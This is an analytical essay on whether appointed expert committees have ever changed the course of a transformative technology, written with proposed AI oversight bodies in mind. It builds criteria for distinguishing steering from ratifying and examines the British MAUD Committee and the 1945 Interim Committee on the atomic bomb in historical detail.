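# Have small appointed expert committees ever steered a transformative technology?

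## What it would mean for a committee to steer a technology

An appointed expert committee is a group of roughly five to forty people whom a government, company or international organisation chooses for their knowledge, rather than by election, to advise or decide on a defined matter. Such committees have judged whether an atomic bomb would work, how long a scientist may grow a human embryo in a dish, and what interest rates should be. Many proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on one. Whether they should depends partly on whether a small appointed committee has ever steered a transformative technology, meaning one that changes warfare, medicine or the economy on a large scale. To steer a technology is to change its direction, timing or limits from what they would otherwise have been. This standard is demanding because a committee can be closely involved in a major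 decision without changing it.

The question has become pressing because AI developers themselves are asking for outside control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, published new appeals for limits on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and government authority to block a model's training or release. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, and alarm among cryptographers led to an emergency review group. Some AI companies already had safety committees or trusts, the European Union had a scientific panel for its AI law, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly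 had set up what the UN calls the first global scientific body on AI.

People who want more such bodies usually point to an older one. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of about five members and starts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a board of independent technical experts to review AI models, and has likened it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms (Claims Journal, 2026). *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a private draft law by Lumiere (2026), has seven commissioners serving fourteen-year terms, as does the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Tilo (2026) makes the comparison explicit in the headline *Establish 'AI Central Bank' to align value with risk at work*. The United Nations panel is modelled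 on the international bodies on climate and biodiversity, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats as evidence that scientific assessment can spur governments to act.

Another precedent is Asilomar, the 1975 conference in California at which molecular biologists agreed on limits for splicing DNA between organisms. Quartz has presented it as something AI researchers could learn from, and Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI's leaders could follow the gene scientists' example. The argument for a new committee depends a good deal on these precedents. They give some reason to trust it if the older committees changed what happened, rather than mostly approving what was coming anyway. Otherwise, the case for a new committee needs a different basis.

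### Advising, deciding and being able to make it stick

An advisory body gives its conclusions to someone else, who decides whether to act on them, while a deciding body's vote takes effect by law or under a company's charter. The European panel is advisory. Its members supply expertise and raise alerts about systemic risks, and the European Commission's AI Office takes enforcement action, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Lumiere's commission would be a deciding body, with the power to certify frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

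A committee's vote has force only if the committee holds a lever, meaning something it can grant or withhold to make others comply. Examples include money, a licence, an interest rate, a product release and a dismissal. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, in response to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring of his company to bank regulation. Karpf argues that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. A body can also borrow its lever from another. Finra, for example, draws its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that delegates part of its oversight.

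It matters just as much whether someone else can override the body's decisions, by law or in practice. The American president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervised AI would be open to political control, as Lawfare points out. Sunstein notes that the Supreme Court has made an exception for the Federal Reserve Board, but he doubts that Congress could give an AI commission the same protection. A president might publicly promise to leave the commissioners alone, but no court would enforce the promise. The central bank is therefore an attractive model, but its most important feature, protection from removal at will, may be out of reach for an AI commission, at least in the United States.

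A body's formal powers are not enough to establish whether it steers a technology. An adviser may in effect decide for a minister who has no opinion of her own, and a board with a veto may spend decades approving whatever management has chosen.

### Four results, and how to tell them apart

A committee can sometimes steer a technology. For example, a government may be about to license a machine, but refuse the licence after the committee objects and not later reverse that decision.

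More often, perhaps, a committee settles the details of a decision that others have already made. For example, a government that has decided to build a machine may ask a committee where to put it and how thick its walls should be. This work can be valuable and may have saved lives, but it doesn't determine whether the machine is built.

A committee can also ratify, which means approving a course that those in power had already taken or would have taken anyway. Officials have good reasons to want this even when they need no advice, since a panel of distinguished names reassures the public and spreads the blame if things go wrong. Finally, those in power may overrule the committee. The same committee can see all these outcomes at different times, so each label applies to a particular decision and only loosely to the committee as a whole.

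An overruled committee is easy to spot, but a committee that steered a technology looks the same from outside as one that ratified a decision already made, because in both cases the experts' recommendation is followed. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. *Was the outcome still open when the body met?* Contracts, budgets and signed orders are better evidence on this than anyone's later recollection.
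2. *Did its view differ from what those in power already wanted?* Sometimes they wanted nothing in particular, or disagreed among themselves, and a committee could then tip the matter without contradicting anybody.
3. *Did the decision follow its view?* This is usually the easiest thing to find out, and it is tempting to stop there.
4. *Did the effect last, and did it reach beyond the body's own country or firm?* A halt that rivals ignore may only move the work elsewhere.
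5. *Would someone else soon have decided the same?* How soon is "soon" depends on the case. Six months can be an age in a war and nothing much in a debate about embryos.

A committee steered a technology if it met while the matter was still undecided, persuaded those in power to adopt a view they had not held, and did so when nobody else was about to. How much it steered depends on how long the effect lasted and how far it spread. Real committees rarely meet or fail these conditions clearly, and the third condition always requires a judgement about what would have happened without the committee.

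### A committee that is always obeyed

In a hypothetical country, the transport ministry appoints nine engineers to advise on which drones may carry parcels over towns. In five years they examine forty models, recommend thirty-six and advise against four. The minister follows their advice every time.

Now suppose a historian finds in the ministry's files that officials had drafted every decision a month before the engineers met. Thirty-six of the aircraft had passed a crash test that the law already required, and four had failed it. Without the nine engineers, the same thirty-six aircraft would have flown over the same towns. The committee had no effect on the technology, even though its advice matched every decision.

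A second committee might matter more even if the minister rejects nine of its ten recommendations. Suppose the tenth persuades her to drop an order she was about to sign, which would have allowed flights at night. Nobody else had objected to the order, and neighbouring countries copy the ban. This committee has steered the technology with an agreement rate of only 10 per cent. Researchers have measured rates of agreement for real committees, but a rate alone would rank these two in the wrong order.

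The ministry's files could also mislead in the other direction. Perhaps the manufacturers knew that nine engineers would review their designs and so didn't submit the worst ones. Abolishing the committee would then change which aircraft reached the ministry, even though reversing its advice on any one of them might change nothing. So the counterfactual, what would probably have happened otherwise, could be that the body never existed or that it existed and gave the opposite advice. These can also differ because a minister who would happily have gone ahead without any committee may not dare to overrule one that has refused in public. A committee's influence on what people submit leaves only faint traces, in the plans they withdrew or redrew before it met.

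### Comparisons of whole systems

Two existing works draw lessons for AI from earlier technologies. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that control worked best where there were physical things to monitor, such as fissile material or weapons tests, and that American export rules could not stop knowledge of encryption from spreading. He also stresses agreement about norms. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to research or deployment, held for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced from different organisms) in the 1970s, when a fairly small community of researchers shared a view of the risks. Consensus was much harder to reach decades later on editing human embryos, because the dispute was partly ethical and many more people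 had a stake.

Vermeer thinks that trusted institutions such as the American National Academies were critical, because researchers who raise an alarm need someone to coordinate the response. But in his account these institutions helped researchers to clarify their own views "rather than acting as independent authorities who dictated results", and their guidelines reflected norms that researchers already held. That sounds closer to ratifying norms than to steering a technology, although writing a norm down can lead the remaining researchers to follow it.

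In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser compare nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph. They argue that scientists did not have sole control in any of the three cases. Even the biologists' celebrated self-restraint over recombinant DNA was a small part of a longer negotiation with officials and citizens, and some American towns wrote their own rules. They conclude that self-policing is not enough, that oversight has to extend beyond the research community, and that reviews have to be repeated.

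Both works compare whole systems of governance, made up of laws, agencies, treaties, markets and professional habits. This makes sense if the aim is to design a system, but it doesn't show what the committee within a system contributed, because a system can work well even if its committee does nothing.

### Why the record misleads

Committees become famous when something large happens near them, so the well-known cases may not be representative. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them for AI. That suits his purpose, but it limits his sample to precedents that advocates remember. Proposals for AI bodies tend not to cite the polygraph, for example. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported only limited scientific evidence that the test was valid, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit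 scientists with helping to keep it out of the courts. Yet employers ignored the experts. The same report estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring. Looking only at famous cases may also hide successes, because people are unlikely to remember a committee that quietly stopped a bad project.

Committee members are also sources for the history of their own work. Vermeer cites Paul Berg, the biologist who led the call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA, for the claim that scientists "universally observed" it. Quartz also quotes Berg calling the resulting guidelines "remarkably effective". Berg includes lawyers, journalists and government officials among the roughly 140 participants at Asilomar, whereas Aidinoff and Kaiser describe a gathering almost entirely of life scientists. Both descriptions could be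 true, but they give quite different impressions of who was in charge.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026) offers a newer example. Part of its evidence is a 2002 task force on intelligence-sharing. Baird says the task force gave the later commission on the September 11 attacks a head start, and that agencies soon began to carry out the task force's recommendations. She notes that she was chief executive of the foundation that convened it. She may well be right about its influence, but participants know more about their own side's efforts than about everyone else's, so her account cannot establish whether the agencies would have changed anyway.

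A committee can shape a choice without a vote by deciding what the choice is about, and this influence is the hardest to trace. Stilgoe observes that at Asilomar the people whom the principles would govern also set the agenda, and he quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's complaint that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that the scientists' restrictions served partly to make government oversight seem less necessary. Blue and Hogan (2024) find the same faults in the invitation-only conference that produced a set of AI principles in 2017. If these critics are right, comparing recommendations with decisions would miss some of these meetings' influence.

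Framing can just as easily limit the committee's influence. Whoever appoints the experts normally writes their terms of reference, and a minister who asks nine engineers how to license night flights safely has already decided that there will be night flights. Even if the engineers give excellent advice and she follows all of it, they will have influenced only how the flights are licensed.

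## The MAUD Committee and the decision to build an atomic bomb, 1940–1942

In the spring of 1940 the British government asked a handful of physicists whether anyone could build a uranium bomb in time to affect the war with Germany. Few people in authority expected them to say yes. Scientists had known for a year that a neutron could split a uranium atom, and that the neutrons released might split others in a chain reaction. But the most promising material for a bomb was uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. If a bomb needed tons of it, no country at war could produce enough.

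In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. In their six-page memorandum, they warned that radioactive fallout would kill indiscriminately, which they thought ruled out using such a weapon (Lee, *Crucial?*, 2022). They still wanted Britain to start work at once, because they could see no defence against a German bomb except the threat of retaliating with one.

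Mark Oliphant, who headed Frisch and Peierls's department, sent their memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior government adviser on air defence. Tizard told the War Cabinet that a useful weapon was very unlikely. A committee under George Thomson of Imperial College London investigated whether one was feasible. It first met in April 1940 and later took the codename MAUD. It began with five physicists and grew to about nine members. Frisch and Peierls, as enemy aliens, could join only a technical sub-committee. The members directed experiments at four universities, so they produced much of the evidence they had to judge.

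The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July 1941 that it had started with "more skepticism than belief" but had changed its mind. It estimated that about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. The chemical company ICI expected that a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943. The members admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but they recommended giving the work the highest priority, expanding it quickly enough to produce a weapon for the war, and collaborating more closely with the United States.

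The MAUD Committee's cost estimate was far too low. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much. An accurate figure might have discouraged the British government, although the Americans later went ahead despite a considerably higher estimate.

Winston Churchill, the prime minister, approved a bomb programme on 30 August 1941, with encouragement from his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Churchill said he was quite content with existing explosives but didn't want to stand in the way of improvement. No other national leader had yet made such a commitment. The committee had turned official scepticism into a programme within weeks, but Britain probably could not have built a bomb alone. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in a letter to the London Review of Books, dismissed the idea of a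 British wartime bomb as nonsense. Whether the committee steered the technology therefore depends mostly on what happened in the United States.

### An American committee with the same question

The Americans had started six months earlier. In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it. The other two members were ordnance officers from the army and navy, and physicists attended as guests.

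The committee's first report, on 1 November 1939, mentioned a bomb as a possibility, but the work received little money. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, records a first payment of $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

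Ord counts both Briggs and Vannevar Bush among those who held the programme back. Bush was the engineer who organised American science for the war, and Briggs's committee reported to him from June 1940. He worried that uranium would yield power but not a weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017).

Bush's own reviewers gave him little reason to hurry. In the spring of 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the work, and the physicist Arthur Compton led the review. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that fission was unlikely to have military importance within two years, though he noted that some British experts expected results sooner. According to Atomic Archive's *Program Review*, his group saw no prospect of a bomb before 1945. In a second review, on 11 July, reviewers looked at the engineering and could not promise any immediate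 applications.

Two governments had put much the same question to experts, and only the British had a confident answer. This was partly because Britain was already at war and under air attack. The British physicists had also worked on the bomb itself, whereas most of the American effort had gone into energy production. Compton's first review considered only a bomb that used a slow reaction, which Ord explains would have fizzled. Having a committee may even have slowed the Americans down, since anyone who worried about uranium could be told that Briggs was looking into it.

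### From Briggs's safe to the president's desk

The British sent their reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In August 1941 Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. He visited Briggs and found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told Briggs's committee about them himself. In late September he went to Berkeley to see Ernest Lawrence, one of the most influential American physicists. He did all this without authority from London. Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist in the American project, later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first.

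Briggs did keep the British findings in his safe, away from working scientists, but not from the two men in charge of the programme. Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, had received a draft of the British report through their London office in July, days after the disappointing second review. Oliphant's main contribution was probably to rouse the scientists working under them.

Conant came under the same pressure in September, when he met Lawrence and Compton in Chicago. He told them he had been urging Bush to put the uranium project "in wraps for the duration of the war", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). But he now said that if they really could make a weapon, the United States had to make it first.

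Thomson gave Conant the official British report on 3 October. Six days later Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on the British findings, the likely cost and the uncertainties. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development but to get his permission before starting production. On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting a joint effort. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply, and by the time he asked for an equal partnership, in June 1942, the Americans were ahead and no longer interested.

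In its third review, on 6 November, Compton's committee (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235 and that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million. It thought that, with every possible effort, bombs might be available in significant numbers in three or four years. Bush forwarded the findings to Roosevelt on 27 November, and Conant announced an "all out" effort to the uranium committee on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned the review on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. By then Bush had appointed the people to run the enlarged programme.

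### Did the report turn the American effort round?

The order of events suggests that the British committee influenced the American decision more than Compton's third review did. Bush went to the president four weeks before that review was ready, and he relied on the British findings. According to the official history in Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner*, the committee's July report "helped the American bomb effort turn the corner". The history attributes this to the report's specific plans and its authors' standing with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt.

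Compton's third review was less independent of the British work than one passage in the Smyth Report suggests. The passage treats the review as an independent evaluation because Compton's committee never received the British report. If that is right, the Americans would have reached a similar conclusion by November anyway, and the British saved them about a month. But Bush had asked Compton to examine the bomb's size and power partly to check the British results. Lawrence, who signed the review, had heard the British case from Oliphant. The reviewers also compared their estimate of the blast with one they had heard attributed to the British physicist G. I. Taylor. They did their own calculations, but much of the question, and probably some of the urgency, came from the British.

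But Lawrence was impatient even without foreign urging. He had complained to Bush about the slow pace before the first review, and Bush responded by making him an adviser to Briggs. New American measurements of uranium-235 were also encouraging, and the Smyth Report cites them as a reason Compton and Lawrence asked for the third review. The two men would surely have kept pressing without the MAUD Committee, and they might eventually have succeeded.

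The attack on Pearl Harbor explains the scale of the project better than the decision to begin it, because Conant had announced the new effort a day earlier. The Nuclear Museum calls large-scale work a foregone conclusion after the attack, and war certainly brought money and haste. Without the British report, though, entering the war might even have slowed the work. The government had two lukewarm reviews and an official who wanted to shelve uranium until peace came, so it would have had good reason to move its physicists to radar.

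Later American verdicts on Britain's contribution were harsh. Lee quotes an official history of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which called the contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering part "practically nil". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thanked the British in August 1945 for their "great contributions", but in his memoirs he called them merely helpful. Hymans notes in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009), however, that Groves also described Churchill in those memoirs as the project's "most effective and enthusiastic supporter".

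National pride probably influenced the accounts on both sides. The American verdicts also deal largely with engineering and with the work of the British scientists who joined the project later, never more than about thirty at the Los Alamos laboratory, rather than with Britain's influence on the decision to build the bomb. Britain could have done a great deal to persuade the United States to build it even if it contributed little to the work that followed. The Smyth Report itself lists the British findings among Bush's reasons for pushing ahead.

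### How many months?

Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the Americans would have started months later without the committee. Ord suggests that individuals such as Briggs, Oliphant and Lawrence may have shifted the date of a working bomb by up to a year or more. Lee is confident that the United States would have built a bomb before Germany even without British help, but she questions whether it would have done so by August 1945.

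The Americans tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Even a two-month delay in 1941, if it had carried through in full, would have left the Americans without a bomb that August. The MAUD Committee warned that any considerable delay would postpone the weapon by the same amount. The Americans might have recovered some of the lost time by spending more, though by the spring of 1942 they already had plenty of money and were short of time. It seems plausible that the committee saved them between three months and a year. On that estimate, the United States would probably have had no bomb in August 1945 without the committee, but would have had one by the end of the following summer.

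This assumes the committee never existed. If it had met and concluded that a bomb was impractical, the effect could have been larger. A distinguished foreign committee would have confirmed Bush's doubts, and Conant might have succeeded in shelving the project until the end of the war.

The committee shares the credit with Frisch and Peierls, whose idea it tested. Its members didn't think the idea was especially hard to find. They warned that the same line of work would probably occur to any capable physicist. According to Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, one member, James Chadwick, had realised by the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible – it was inevitable". But Frisch and Peierls had little access to politicians, and their memorandum was only a calculation. The committee added experiments, an industrial timetable and the backing of scientists whom officials trusted.

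In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked as private secretary to a British minister, passed a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow. Ord points out that the Soviets therefore had it at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier.

The MAUD Committee did steer a transformative technology, mainly by bringing it forward. It had no power to compel governments, but it succeeded because it told them they could have something they would badly want. Its success in 1941 is poor evidence that a committee advising restraint can persuade governments to give something up. The MAUD Committee did not try to restrain anyone. Frisch and Peierls had raised the moral objection to using the bomb, but the committee's recommendations dealt only with how to get one. In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, the secretary of war,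 the army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Ord reports that Bush then told the project's scientists that policy was not theirs to discuss.

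## The Interim Committee and the use of the atomic bomb, 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and was a few months from a working bomb. Roosevelt died in April. His successor, Harry Truman, had known nothing about the project as vice-president. With Truman's approval, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up a small committee in early May to advise on atomic energy. He called it the Interim Committee because it would last only until a permanent body replaced it.

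Stimson chaired the committee, and his assistant George Harrison stood in when he was away. Three members were scientists or engineers: Bush and Conant, from the bomb programme, and the physicist Karl Compton. The others were Navy Under Secretary Ralph Bard, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and became secretary of state in July. A Scientific Panel advised the committee. Its members were the physicists Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Karl's brother Arthur Compton, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

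The committee's charter, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covered "temporary war controls and later publicity", postwar research and the laws that atomic energy would need. It did not mention whether or how to use the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* includes wartime use in the committee's task, probably because the members ended up discussing it. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (2007) finds that nobody had intended the committee to set targeting policy.

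General Groves, who headed the project and attended several of the meetings, later said more bluntly that the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. If so, the committee was set up to ratify decisions. Groves rarely felt he needed advice, so he may have underrated what Stimson hoped to learn from the committee, but he was well placed to know how the army saw it.

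### Five weeks in the spring

Another group, the Target Committee, had already started choosing targets. Its members were air force officers and scientists from the project, including the mathematician John von Neumann. At their first meeting, on 27 April, they decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across. They met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office. Derry and Ramsey (1945), in *Target Committee Recommendations*, recorded that a target also had to be vulnerable to blast and likely to still be undamaged in August. The first four choices were Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the Kokura Arsenal, one of Japan's largest weapons works. Kyoto had a million inhabitants and was an intellectual centre, and the members thought its people "more apt to appreciate the significance of such a weapon".

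On 28 May the Target Committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as targets. Its members agreed to disregard the cities' factories, which were small and scattered around the edges, and to drop the first bomb on the centre of whichever city was attacked. They left the exact aiming point to the airmen. McGeorge Bundy, later a presidential adviser, wrote that "the true object of attack was the city itself" (quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction*, 2015).

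Stimson, then 77, did not know about these recommendations. He had long objected to the deliberate killing of civilians, and on 16 May he had told Truman that the rule of sparing them should apply "as far as possible" to new weapons too. On 29 May he discussed the bomb with General George Marshall, the army chief of staff. According to the note of their conversation quoted in *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009), Marshall suggested using the bomb first on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a complete result, the Americans could name several manufacturing areas and warn the people there to leave before destroying those areas.

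The next morning Stimson sent for Groves and asked to see the target list. Groves tried to put him off, saying he would rather show it to Marshall first. Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin", and then he and Marshall rejected the list. In his memoirs Groves described an argument about Kyoto. But on the day itself he wrote that the two men "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". Malloy infers from this that they objected to more than one city.

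The Interim Committee met on 31 May with the Scientific Panel, Marshall and Groves. They spent most of the morning on postwar questions, especially what to tell the Soviet Union. Over lunch they discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese instead of attacking a city, an idea the Department of Energy credits to Lawrence. Others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Oppenheimer and Groves said that only a real target full of buildings would show what it could do. The committee seems to have discussed a demonstration very little after that lunch.

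Marshall had left by the time the meeting turned to targets in the afternoon. Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make "a profound psychological impression" on as many inhabitants as possible. To meet both conditions, Conant proposed targeting an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. On 1 June, after the members had heard from industrialists about how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up, Byrnes moved that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning. The others agreed, adding that the final choice of target was essentially a military decision. Formally, this was advice to the secretary of war, Stimson, who also chaired the committee.

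Secretary of War Henry Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June. He complained about the bombing of Japanese cities with ordinary explosives and firebombs, saying that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also worried that the air force might leave no city intact enough to show what the new weapon could do. Truman laughed and said he understood.

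### What was already settled

Malloy finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb. Officials argued about how, where and when to use it. The lunchtime conversation about a demonstration came closest to questioning its use, but the participants were still discussing how best to use a weapon in the war. Arthur Compton remembered that its use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start.

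In his earlier article Malloy goes further, arguing that engineers had largely fixed the kind of target more than a year before the Interim Committee met. In May 1943 a committee that included Bush and Conant had favoured an attack on Japanese warships in the Pacific harbour of Truk, partly because a bomb that failed to explode would sink where the Japanese could not easily recover it. Los Alamos began work on bombs that would explode underwater as well as in the air. In December 1943 Oppenheimer, worried that his staff were pursuing too many designs, recommended postponing the underwater ones, and the engineers soon abandoned them for the rest of the war.

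A bomb that explodes in the air flattens light buildings over a wide area but does much less damage to warships and bunkers. The plane also had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and airmen could not count on hitting a small target from that height. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning the device into a usable bomb, told Groves in May 1944 that the plan was to damage as many "dwellings and factories" as possible. Later that year he dismissed the idea of a desert test before foreign observers, saying they would feel "intense disappointment". Nobody seems to have deliberately hidden any of this from Washington, and Conant had received briefings at Los Alamos that made the intended target fairly clear. Stimson and Marshall either did not grasp what the design implied or thought they could return to the question later.

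This account persuasively explains why a city was the easiest target, but it doesn't show that nothing else was possible. The Target Committee had considered the Kokura Arsenal, which measured about 4,100 by 2,000 feet, and thought that a well-placed bomb would wreck both its solid structures and the weaker buildings around it. Marshall told Groves on 13 June that he preferred Kokura. The city was the primary target on 9 August, with the arsenal as the aiming point, but smoke hid the arsenal and the crew flew on to Nagasaki. An attack on Kokura would also have killed a great many civilians, but the military could have aimed at the kind of target Conant had described.

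The Interim Committee did not determine where the bomb was aimed at Hiroshima. On 31 May Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided three days earlier to disregard factories when choosing where to aim, but Malloy finds no evidence that he told Stimson or Conant, then or later. The crew chose a T-shaped bridge in the city centre because it was easy to recognise from the air. The bomb destroyed the centre, left the main war plants on the outskirts largely untouched, and killed about 80,000 people at once.

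The aiming point at Nagasaki was also in a residential district, but cloud covered the city and the bomb fell several miles away, between two war plants. Hills shielded much of the housing. Although this bomb was more powerful, it killed about 35,000 people immediately, fewer than half as many as at Hiroshima. These figures are rough, but they suggest that moving the aiming point within a city could save tens of thousands of lives. The Interim Committee had given advice on where in a city to aim, but it had no effect because the airmen followed the Target Committee instead.

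### The objectors

On 2 June Arthur Compton told the staff of his Chicago laboratory about the Interim Committee's conclusions. Some of them responded with a report, written by a group that James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired and to which Leo Szilard was a main contributor. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and recommended showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. Their argument was mostly about what would follow the war. They thought that if the United States used the bomb first and without notice, other countries would not trust it to negotiate international control, and an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after".

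Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June and urged him to study it, but raised doubts about its recommendations. The Scientific Panel gave its own answer four days later. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, yet whether a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender was one of those problems. Oppenheimer later admitted that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". The committee's meetings had included no expert on the country.

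Oppenheimer signed the letter for all four panel members, who were less united than it suggested. The letter acknowledged disagreement among their colleagues, but Malloy reports that the panel itself was badly divided and that Lawrence apparently kept arguing for a demonstration.

On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice on targets and timing. It did adopt one idea that had wide support among the scientists, recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming Potsdam conference. The panel had wanted the United States to inform the Soviet Union, France and China and invite suggestions on cooperation. At Potsdam, Truman only hinted to Stalin that the weapon existed.

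Bard changed his mind after the vote. In a memorandum of 27 June he asked for a preliminary warning to Japan so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison passed this to Stimson the next day. Burr (2005) notes in his commentary on the declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, that historians disagree about whether Bard then met Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard put his case to Truman, who said he had already examined the question thoroughly. Barton Bernstein points out that Bard later denied any such meeting, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Either way, the memorandum had no effect. Szilard tried once more in July with a petition that about 68 of the project's scientists signed, but Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it.

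### How Stimson saved Kyoto

Groves did not accept Kyoto's removal from the target list. On 21 July he got Harrison to cable Stimson at Potsdam, asking him to approve Kyoto, Stimson's "pet city", as the first choice. Stimson refused again, and Truman supported him. Groves then gave up, and Nagasaki replaced Kyoto on the list.

Stimson had visited Kyoto in the 1920s, though Wellerstein rejects the popular story that he honeymooned there (*Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, 2023). Stimson told Groves that the choice of targets should take account of America's position in the world after the war, and that destroying Japan's cultural capital would damage that position.

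Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list is a much clearer case of changing an outcome than anything the committee did. Kyoto had been at the top of the list, and Groves, the general in charge, asked more than once to bomb it. It survived because Stimson objected and Groves needed his approval for the targets. Stimson acted outside the committee and didn't ask for its opinion.

But Stimson did not use the same authority to enforce the committee's advice to target a war plant. At Potsdam he questioned General Henry Arnold, the head of the air force, about targets on three consecutive days, and one of Stimson's concerns was the killing of women and children. On 25 July he nevertheless approved Groves's directive, which named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki and left other decisions to commanders in the Pacific. It also allowed them to drop further bombs as soon as these were ready,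 without a new order from Washington.

### What the president understood

The argument over Kyoto may have misled Truman. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He added that the target would be "a purely military one", but no city on the list fitted that description.

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes this entry seriously. According to Ross's review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks historians have spent too long on why Truman decided to drop the bomb, and doubts that Truman understood the decision or made one at all. The project was "essentially self-sustaining" and did not need his input. Stimson, determined to save Kyoto, exaggerated the difference between it and Hiroshima, and Truman came away believing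 that he had chosen a military base over a city. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, mentions two more pieces of Wellerstein's evidence: Stimson's notes of his briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement that Truman received named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

Truman's behaviour after the bombings fits this reading. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he forbade dropping another atomic bomb on Japan without his express authority. Groves expected to have a third bomb ready within about a week. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

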